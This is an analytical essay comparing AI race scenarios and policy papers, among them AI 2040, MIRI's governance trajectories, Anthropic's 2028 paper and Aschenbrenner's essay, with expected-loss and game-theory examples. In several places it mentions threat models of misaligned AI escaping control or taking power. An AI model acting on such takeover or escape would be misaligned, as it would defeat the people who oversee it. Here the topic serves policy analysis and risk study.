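In July 2026 AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario it presents as a recommendation. Superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial account that quotes the scenario at length, both countries declare their computing power and pause the training of new models. Training resumes under rules that require frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give access to their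 models, though AI Futures Project advises against releasing the weights.

This plan uses the location of the chips as a safety measure. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its in Mongolia, so each country's machines are exposed to the other's army. If the agreement collapsed, each country would be expected to destroy its own machines before the other could seize them. Neither could then break the deal and race ahead with the computing power it had built up while the deal held.

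*AI 2040* keeps the United States in front, and its lead helps to explain why China signs a deal. In 2029 China is well behind in capabilities and computing power and can expect to fall further behind, so a deal protects it. The summary's author concludes that a treaty would be harder to reach if the United States lost its lead. If the two countries swapped positions, Washington might be eager for a deal and Beijing might ask why it should stop. According to the same summary, the authors assume that the United States acts in the best interests of itself and the world, while China acts as it would in reality. If China led, they would have to decide whether its government deserved the more generous assumption.

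Axios' *First look* (2026) describes this plan as several companies in several countries moving slowly towards superintelligence together, with no country meant to arrive alone. Since *AI 2027*, the group has written about three close American competitors instead of one dominant company, moved the default arrival of superintelligence to 2030, and turned from predicting a race to proposing a way out of it. These are large changes, but in each version the United States starts ahead of China.

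### Scenarios that begin with policy or market structure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, regards human loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a paper from its governance team, describes four scenarios and rates each for four kinds of catastrophe. In these ratings, "lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

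| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Only the US National Project scenario specifies a leading country. In it, the American government races to develop advanced AI and to control its development everywhere else, an idea that Barnett and Scher take partly from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They rate the risk of misuse as low because they think a central project would keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. But they think it would also provoke an arms race, might produce a misaligned system, and could help a small group seize power at home. They do not rate the scenario well for loss of control, war or lock-in, even though America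 leads.

Barnett and Scher do not rate a Chinese National Project for comparison. If they did, its risk of loss of control would also be high, because they base that rating on haste and on how little anyone understands these systems, which would apply equally to China. Its lock-in rating would also have to be high, because that is the top of their scale. Someone who believes that a permanent Chinese dictatorship is more likely than a permanent American one could not express that in these ratings.

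The other three trajectories do not depend on which country leads. Under Light-Touch, private companies carry on much as they do now, and widely available models help malicious users. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries hold one another back by threatening to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead. This threat would apply to either a Chinese or an American leader, provided that rivals could see into the project and reach it. The two countries may differ in how well they can hide their work. Under Off Switch and Halt, governments first build the means to stop dangerous development and then use them. Barnett and Scher prefer this last trajectory and consider the risks of all the others unacceptable.

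A follow-up, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. Its members would limit the computation used in training and track AI chips to check compliance. A halt would need the cooperation of both countries, whichever was ahead.

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), leaves the leading country out of its framework. Its five scenarios are built on two variables, the speed of progress and the concentration of development. AI either speeds up its own development and becomes fully autonomous, or progress levels off and companies make narrower products. Development is either dominated by a single actor or split among several competitors. Each scenario has two endings.

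The stories still involve countries, and CFG includes competition between states among their themes. But changing the country does not by itself move a story to another part of the framework. A dominant Chinese company and a dominant American one both count as "centralised". The framework is useful for asking what concentrated power does, but much less useful for asking whether it matters who holds it. In a centralised scenario where people keep control of the AI, changing the country would probably change the ending because a different government could give the AI orders.

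### What the comparison supports

The table gives the likely effect of a wide swap, with China in the lead.

| Scenario | Leader and role of location | Main harm | What changes the outcome, in the authors' view | With a Chinese leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | US, assumed | Misaligned AI kills humanity | Slowing down when warning signs appear | Much the same ending |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | US, assumed | A small committee may keep power | Safer design, paid for with extra computing power | Pause harder to afford; different rulers |
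| AI Futures Project, competing AIs | US, assumed; brief Chinese lead results from theft | Misaligned AIs take most of space | Several companies, one with an aligned model | Depends on how many developers China has |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | US, assumed | Loss of control, which the plan tries to prevent | A verified US–China deal | US keener on a deal, China perhaps less so |
| Barnett and Scher, US National Project | US, part of the definition | Loss of control, war, lock-in | An international halt | Same accident risk; different regime |
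| Barnett and Scher, other three | Absent | Varies | The ability to restrict development | Little direct change |
| CFG, five scenarios | Absent from the framework | Varies | Speed and concentration | Matters most if one actor dominates |

The leading country's location matters less in scenarios about loss of control than in scenarios about state power. In *AI 2027*, the leader's nationality makes almost no difference to the ending in which nobody controls the AI, but a large difference to the ending in which a committee does. Location is also central to Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028. But concern about state power does not always favour an American lead. Barnett and Scher, for example, rate lock-in as a high risk under a US project.

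The slowdown ending complicates this pattern because the leader's country affects even the accident risk: the United States has enough spare chips for a safer model. That advantage comes from the current distribution of chips and could move to another country. Someone who accepts the story therefore has a reason to care who has the most computing power, and only an indirect reason to care about political systems.

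The agreement between these works is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because their authors belong to overlapping circles. Larsen did research at MIRI before he worked on *AI 2027*, and Barnett and Scher cite *AI 2027* to support their view that AI may soon surpass people at most mental tasks. CFG gathered informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. Most of these authors were already worried about misalignment, so it is unsurprising that in their stories an AI's goals matter more than the country where it was built. People with other worries might have written different stories.

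### Leaders that nobody has written about

None of these scenarios follows a Chinese developer that takes the lead through its own work and keeps it. The nearest case is the month in late 2027 when DeepCent is ahead with the help of a stolen American model. Writing such a scenario would mean deciding whether Chinese officials would halt a profitable system on ambiguous evidence, and whether American companies would respond to a lasting Chinese lead by testing more or testing less. The existing scenarios describe in detail what an American leader might do under pressure, but readers can only guess what a Chinese one would do.

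Such a story would also need to address open weights. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent joins a secretive national programme, but many real Chinese developers publish their models. A Chinese developer that took the lead and kept publishing would give up much of that lead with each release. Barnett and Scher expect the open release of highly capable models to greatly increase the danger from malicious users. The swap might then change the ending, because many groups would have the system and no government would control it.

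Europe, Japan and South Korea appear only as bystanders or junior partners. In *AI 2027*, European leaders call for an independent effort but lack the capabilities for one, and Britain's AI safety institute has no access to OpenBrain's best models. In the scenario with three American companies, close allies such as Japan, South Korea, Germany and France get seats with limited votes on the committee that oversees American AI.

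A scenario with a South Korean leader would be especially informative. The United States and China differ in political system, computing power and military strength, so replacing one with the other as leader cannot show which difference matters. A South Korean company would answer to a democratic government that depends on the United States for its defence and has China as a neighbour. If that story ended as badly as the race in *AI 2027*, democratic leadership would look like weak protection against a race. To make a good ending plausible, the author would have to explain how a small country had kept two much larger ones from stealing the system or taking it over.

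## The case that democracies should lead

Many American AI executives and officials want democracies to build the most advanced AI before authoritarian states do. Most of them accept that AI would be dangerous even if democracies led, but argue that a Chinese lead, or even a close contest with China, would make it more dangerous. Anthropic's 2028 paper, published in May 2026, makes this case at length.

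### Two futures for 2028

In the first of the paper's two futures, the US government has tightened export controls and spent more on enforcing them. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gain in 2028. Anthropic expects this delay to give democracies time to set rules for the technology. In this future, American AI runs much of the world economy, Chinese companies have few foreign customers outside a small group of autocracies, and American officials have more to bargain with in talks with China.

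In the second future, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies still get American chips through smuggling, foreign data centres and looser export rules, and they continue to distil American models. China adopts AI in its economy and army faster than the United States does. Its military hackers get into infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres across the developing world with older Chinese chips, which China can spare because it has American ones for its own use.

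To reach the first future, Anthropic recommends that the American government stop chip smuggling, remote access to chips abroad and leaks of chipmaking equipment. It also recommends punishing distillation, helping American companies detect it, and promoting American AI to foreign buyers. The second future follows if Washington leaves the gaps open or relaxes its controls. The American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres has since narrowed one of those gaps.

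The United States leads in both futures, by a wide margin in the first and by a few months in the second. Anthropic warns in the introduction that Chinese companies could overtake American ones, but neither future shows this happening. The two futures also differ in how fast each country adopts AI and who sells it abroad, so a reader cannot tell how much of the harm in the second comes from the narrow gap between models.

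### Repression without people

Anthropic first argues that AI could end authoritarian governments' dependence on human enforcers. It cites Xinjiang as evidence of what China's ruling party would do with better tools. Security agencies there have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner explains why it matters that dictators depend on human enforcers. He imagines a robotic army and police force that obey one leader perfectly and, unlike human soldiers, would never join a coup or refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems could also question every citizen, using lie detection that hardly ever fails. No past dictatorship has been permanent, he writes, but this one could be. He is unsure what the right values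 are and doesn't assume they are Western ones, so he prefers democracy because free societies can discover and correct their mistakes.

This argument depends heavily on the kind of government and much less on the size of the lead, which makes it harder to use as a justification for a large American lead. A government can automate surveillance of its own citizens with models a year or two behind the frontier, so an American lead might only delay repression in China. The lead would achieve more if it also limited China's computing power for running models or its sales of surveillance technology. Anthropic says Chinese exports have already helped other autocrats stifle dissent.

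Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is sceptical that exports of Chinese technology spread repression. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who recall that American officials once expected the internet to spread democracy. The internet did not free China, Russia or Iran, and Yoo and Mueller see no more reason to expect Chinese internet technology to make non-authoritarian governments repressive. This is some reassurance for democracies, but not for people already living under the autocrats Anthropic is worried about.

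### How quickly a lead becomes military power

Anthropic's second argument is that the country with the best AI will soon have the strongest military. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a country with 100 million AI "geniuses" in a data centre. The country could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to making drones and 10 million to intelligence work. He thinks an opposing army whose AI is three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

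Aschenbrenner compares such a lead to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 people and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be equally decisive. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the weaker side, because AI could help find its submarines and mobile missile launchers.

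Any leader that far ahead would have this power, so the argument favours democracies only if they are less likely to attack or coerce others.

Ding mainly objects to Anthropic's claim that a government could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years". He traces the claim to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where developers have cut the time to design and test new weapons to weeks. He thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in drones there. He found in his historical research that electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly by improving communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If both armies need many years to absorb a new model, having it a year earlier will matter much less.

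AI could spread faster than electricity because it can do part of the work of installing itself. Goldstein reports in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. But Anthropic is a software company using its own product, while an army has to buy equipment, retrain people and learn when to trust the system. Even software teams have had to adapt. Ding describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product entirely with AI and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor code.

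Anthropic's claim is most convincing for hacking, because a government can use a model that finds software flaws as soon as the model is ready. Ding concedes that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require a developer to share such a model's discoveries with the government first, although the rules are unclear about who has to report and what. But he is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

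### Setting norms and having time to spare

Anthropic's third argument is that the leader will set the rules for everyone else. In the first future it describes, the American lead attracts allies, who enlarge the market for American AI and help to set global standards. This strengthens the lead. Amodei proposes organising the alliance as a coalition of democracies that share chips with one another and deny them to outsiders. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's safety standards and rejected AI-powered repression, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join.

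This argument needs both a lead, which gives other countries a reason to join, and democratic government, which is supposed to make the rules worth joining for. But in Anthropic's second future, China gains influence abroad without having the best models, so widespread use may shape norms more than a lead in capability does. Ding also thinks dividing AI into an American system and a Chinese one is unrealistic. Perplexity, an American AI company, offers its subscribers the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and previously offered a DeepSeek model retrained to remove censorship.

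The fourth argument is that a close race makes both sides less careful. Aschenbrenner says a country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, could give up part of it for safety, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment or using much of its computing power for safety research.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a large lead would make it easier to reach an agreement with China. He considers an early treaty unstable because either country could secretly race ahead and gain a decisive advantage. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it could promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits in return. The offer would need careful timing, since a government that expected to lose might try sabotage first. Anthropic also thinks safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United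 States is far ahead.

This fourth argument depends only on the size of the lead. A Chinese developer with a two-year lead would have just as much time for safety work as an American one. Preferring an American leader also requires believing that American developers would use the time better, and Anthropic says that safety practices in Chinese companies are weaker. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead is safer. He adds that tighter chip controls would damage the cooperation Anthropic says it wants, especially if the two countries later needed to use the chips to verify an agreement.

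Anthropic's first scenario does not show anyone using the lead to pause for safety work. American models are still pulling further ahead in 2028, and the gap would probably have narrowed if the leading companies had stopped for six months to do that work. The scenario shows how the United States could gain time, but not that it would use it for safety.

### From a 2024 essay to government policy

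When Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, he thought China's leaders had not yet grasped the importance of AGI. He expected China to catch up by stealing American algorithms and building power plants and data centres faster than the United States. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than his political ones. Aschenbrenner had expected Washington to tighten security as AI improved, but it relaxed some export controls.

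Anthropic publicly took a similar position after an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that democracies must lead in AI and that authoritarian countries must not use it to establish global military dominance. That December, Chhabra (2025) testified for the company before a US Senate committee and called access to advanced chips his most important point.

The US government published its own plan, "Winning the Race", in July 2025. Its official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, describes "a race to achieve global dominance". *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reproduces much of the plan's introduction with comments. The introduction says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, and it compares the contest to the space race.

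The US government and Anthropic agree on several policies, including stricter enforcement of chip controls and more exports of American AI, but for different reasons. The government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, promises economic growth, well-paid jobs and scientific discoveries, and says AI should reflect free speech and American values. It mostly treats regulation as an obstacle, and would limit federal AI funding for states whose AI rules are too burdensome. It also calls for research into how AI models work and for tests of whether they could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. But its introduction never suggests that a lead would let American companies slow down.

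Anthropic and the administration therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same rivalry, and a politician can accept everything Anthropic says about China while rejecting what it says about regulation. Amodei wants tighter export controls so that American companies can develop models more carefully, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Hass observed that the administration uses the race to justify limiting regulation.

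### The authors' commercial interest

Anthropic would profit from limits on its Chinese competitors. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that Anthropic released its paper during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, preparing to go public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

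Cheap Chinese models threaten that business. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies called for slower development just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting their prices. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, fears the companies will form a "safety cartel" and write rules that keep competitors out. Both still believe the companies' safety concerns are at least partly genuine.

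Amodei replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is true of some decisions but not others. Some AI workers, not only executives, are also concerned about speed. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that these workers asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Using those tools could cost their employers money.

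Anthropic's financial interest does not make its argument wrong, and outsiders can judge much of it for themselves. They can study surveillance in Xinjiang or ask how a dictator might use obedient robots. They have more reason for caution when they must rely on Anthropic's own data. Its accusation about distillation, for instance, rests on its own count of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Ding, another problem is that many people with the expertise to criticise the paper now work for Anthropic or hope to, including former officials who shaped American AI policy under President Biden.

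### American companies and other democracies

Anthropic writes about leadership by "democracies", but every leading developer in the first future it describes is in the United States. Companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands appear in the paper only as suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment. The US plan likewise calls for allies to build on American technology and adopt American export controls. It suggests tariffs and other trade measures against allies that supply restricted goods to China.

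Other democracies may have little control over a system that is supposed to protect them. In June 2026, according to Goldstein, the US Commerce Department cited unspecified security concerns when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from its two newest models. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS had warned a year earlier that talk of "dominance" would make it harder to win over foreign governments already anxious about such dependence.

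Amodei's coalition is partly an answer to this. Its members would keep their sovereignty, share chips freely and defend one another against hostile AI. Amodei also accepts that democratic governments need restraints. He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and require them to respond to courts and legislatures, and he does not think powerful AI can safely be left entirely to governments or to companies. The coalition is only a proposal so far, and the order of June 2026 shows that Washington can act alone.

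### The futures left out

Anthropic's paper supports talks with China but has no scenario in which the United States and China agree to limit AI. Ding calls the choice between democratic and authoritarian AI a false one and thinks several other futures are more likely. In June 2026, three weeks after the paper, Anthropic itself warned that AI systems able to build their successors might escape human control. It said a meaningful slowdown would require developers in several countries to stop and verify that the others had stopped. Goldstein notes that this second document never mentions China, although a global pause would be impossible without China's participation.

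Supporters of a democratic lead can reply that a negotiated future is easier to imagine than to bring about. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes this objection to the US–China agreement in *AI 2040*. Both countries may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about which of them keeps the technological lead. *AI 2040* itself gives the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years. This risk is a strong reason not to count on a deal, but a weaker reason to leave one out of a set of scenarios, since Anthropic's first future also depends on governments making difficult choices.

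Amodei has since become more open to negotiation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his plan for slowing frontier development includes trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments, though he would keep the export controls in place during any talks. He has also welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

The paper also leaves out the possibility that the United States wins the race and then loses control of its AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. If the United States does lose control, the arguments about repression, military power and norms become much weaker.

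Amodei answers that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI. He believes they can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Aschenbrenner also expects the safety problems to be severe, and he wants a long lead mainly to allow time to solve them. Whether either is right depends on how hard those problems are. If solving them takes five years, a lead of 12 to 24 months will not be enough, and the United States will have to either slow down without a lead to protect it or reach an agreement with China after all.

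## The case that the race is the danger, whoever leads

Some researchers think the attempt to reach superintelligence first is the main danger. If a system escapes its makers' control, people everywhere will suffer, whichever country built it. Haste makes such an escape more likely, so a country that races to protect itself may end up less safe.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing narrowly. A country races if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. The Trump administration fits this definition fairly well. The paper also counts Amodei as a supporter of racing, but his more recent plan fits only half of the definition, since he wants American companies to slow down too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that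 a country can also seek a general lead in technology without trying to build superintelligence.

### How a race could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions that supporters of racing usually make. The first is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, meaning that it could overpower any other country, even one with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments are rational, understand this and put their own survival first. Supporters need both assumptions, because coming second would be tolerable if superintelligence were not decisive, and there would be no race for the United States to win if China's government did not understand its importance.

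Katzke and Futerman then ask what a rational Chinese government would do if it learned that the United States was close. An American system that could disable China's nuclear weapons would leave China at America's mercy, so China might risk a limited attack on American data centres or chip factories, or steal the model. The American lead will not last if China can steal the model, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

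They consider three ways the United States might escape this problem. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide its project, but rivals could probably detect its energy use, construction and movements of researchers. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, which would require a race so close that neither country could spare time for safety.

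Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three dangers in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*: a rival might overtake the United States, the race might start a war, and humans might lose control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a government would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But a race could make war more likely in other ways. Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two rivals might both expect to win. A country falling behind might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a race would add to the tension over the island.

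If Chinese officials do think superintelligence is science fiction, they are less likely to attack, but also less likely to race. The argument about war is therefore strongest against someone like Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to be decisive and China's leaders to realise it. He proposes that the United States negotiate safety rules from a large lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that China would have to let the United States finish, and that the US government would then have to want the rules. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

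Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk of humans losing control of superintelligence is greater if it would give a country a decisive military advantage, though they take no position on how likely that loss of control is. A system that could defeat any army would be extremely dangerous if nobody could control it. A country could also gain such an advantage only if AI improved very quickly, because slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. Very fast progress would leave the least time to develop methods of control. It is therefore hard for supporters of racing to claim both that superintelligence would be decisive and that it would be manageable.

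### More than one kind of catastrophe

Supporters of racing often reply that technical research can make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that misalignment is only one of several possible catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad. They list five:

- Misaligned AI takes power from humans.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate the world.
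- A country starts a war to stop a rival from building AGI.
- Rapid changes weaken one institution after another until society collapses.
- Competition pushes people to hand more and more decisions to AI until they no longer control society, even though each system does what its user wants.

Solving the technical problem of alignment would prevent only the first of these. Preventing the others also requires treaties, laws and stronger institutions, which take time to build.

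Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not put probabilities on these catastrophes, but a simple example shows how the risks add up. Suppose that an AI takeover, a war and a collapse of institutions each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, and that the three are independent. The chance of at least one is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.27, or 27 per cent

If racing raises each risk to 15 per cent, the total becomes:

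1 − (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85) = 0.39, or 39 per cent

If researchers solved alignment and eliminated the risk of a takeover, racing would still leave a 28 per cent chance of war or collapse. That is about the same as the total risk of takeover, war and collapse without a race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the risks independent because they rest on different assumptions, so a person who rejects one has little reason to reject the rest. But the risks may not be statistically independent, because a war, for example, could bring down institutions. Racing would raise the total risk from 10 to 15 per cent if the three catastrophes always happened together, and from 30 to 45 per cent if no two of them could ever happen together. Reducing one risk may even increase another, because an AI system that reliably obeys people is also easier to misuse.

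The example also assumes that racing makes every risk worse. Supporters of racing can object that safety researchers need powerful models to study and to help with their work, so slower AI progress would mean slower safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if a race doubles the pace of AI development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models, so they know less about safety when they reach any given level of capability. This reply is weaker if a race also brings in much more money and computing power and developers spend enough of it on safety. But many safety methods are tests for dangerous behaviour, which achieve little if a developer won't stop when a model fails.

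### How bad a rival's victory would have to be

Racing may still be worth the added danger if it prevents something worse. Suppose that, if no catastrophe happens, a rival has a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage when the United States holds back and a 20 per cent chance when it races. Count a catastrophe as a loss of 1 and the rival's victory as a loss of L. The expected losses are then:

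Holding back: 0.271 + (0.729 × 0.5 × L)

Racing: 0.386 + (0.614 × 0.2 × L)

Racing has the lower expected loss only if L is more than about 0.48, meaning that a rival's victory would be at least about half as bad as a catastrophe that kills 100 million people or more. This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe, holding back / racing | Chance that the rival wins if there is no catastrophe, holding back / racing | Racing is worthwhile if the rival's victory is at least |
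|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 27% / 39% | 50% / 20% | 48% as bad as a catastrophe |
| Racing does little to stop the rival | 27% / 39% | 50% / 40% | 97% as bad |
| The rival races anyway | 36% / 39% | 50% / 20% | 11% as bad |

The last case assumes that the rival's racing has already raised each of the three risks to 14 per cent. American restraint would then prevent little of the danger, and racing would be justified even if a Chinese victory were only moderately bad.

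Katzke and Futerman give their own example in which racing is rational. The United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If the US government considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. It would stop if it thought Chinese dominance was less than about 44 per cent as bad as losing control, assuming that China's system also had a 10 per cent chance of escaping control.

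*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives similar results using a mathematical model. The model assumes that a country which races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. In one case, two countries are evenly matched, the winner gains everything and there is little uncertainty about who will win. If the rival has paused, racing is the better choice when the rival's victory would be more than about 39 per cent as bad as losing control. If the rival is racing, the threshold falls to about 10 per cent. Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about losing control, which would make a pause more attractive, but their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and government measures from 2023 and 2024.

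### Whether the rival would race anyway

The most common objection to restraint is that it would hand the lead to China. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which objected to a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment. According to *counter considerations on ai arms races*, people who favour racing usually claim that China would race whatever the United States did.

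Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because each country's choice affects the other's. A government that races may convince its rival that it has to race too, while one that holds back can offer an agreement.

They present the choice as a game, with a score for each possible outcome, and change the scores as their argument proceeds.

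| Outcome for one country | View of racing's supporters | Adding the risks of a race | Doubting that the winner gains a decisive advantage | Adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The supporters' scores form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Making a race more dangerous does not change this. Even after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the value of winning, a country loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and still gains if its rival races. A country has a reason to hold back only once they add the benefits of cooperation. Their case for restraint therefore depends heavily on whether cooperation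 would work.

If it would, the game becomes a trust dilemma. Both countries prefer that neither races, but each will race if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman reach the same conclusion with different scores: 10 for each country if neither races, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. On these scores, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final scores, that chance must exceed 33 per cent. They intended the scores mainly to rank the outcomes, so these percentages are only rough illustrations. But the percentages show why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive imperfect inspections.

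Inspections have often been an obstacle to arms control. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who found that an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be an easier case, because it would need huge data centres that other countries can see and would be distinct from most civilian AI. The distinction from civilian AI is doubtful, because companies sell their frontier models to the public, and a model that writes software for customers can also help to build its successor. Better algorithms may also eventually let developers do without huge data centres, which would make any agreement harder to check.

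China's current behavior is also evidence of whether it would race anyway. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, argues that China is not racing to reach superintelligence and dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He accepts that China competes in AI, but sees its strategy as aimed at long-term development in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) likewise describes the real race to AGI as mainly among companies headquartered in the United States.

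In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a journalist who has worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh traces the history of the race story. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.

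These examples are good evidence that companies have used the race to get money and avoid regulation, but weaker evidence about China's intentions. Transformer reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, though their companies have much less money than American ones. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to how China talks and behaves in public. Ó hÉigeartaigh's main fear is that the story will become true because people believe it, which could happen even if China isn't racing yet.

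If the race is mainly among American companies, an agreement with China would not stop it. The US government could slow it by regulating those companies, without China's consent. But China could still catch up during an American pause without making a special effort to win. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare argue that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge about AI spreads quickly. That spread makes a lead less valuable, because rivals can copy or steal much of the knowledge behind it, and makes a pause more damaging to anyone who wants to stay ahead.

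### If alignment is easy or dictatorship is permanent

The case against racing also weakens if developers can avoid misalignment without much extra time. In the original example, removing the risk of a takeover lowers the threshold for racing from 48 to 34 per cent, and removing the risk of war as well lowers it to 18 per cent. A person who expects AI to be easy to control and nuclear weapons to keep the peace could reasonably choose to race even if a Chinese victory would be much less bad than a catastrophe.

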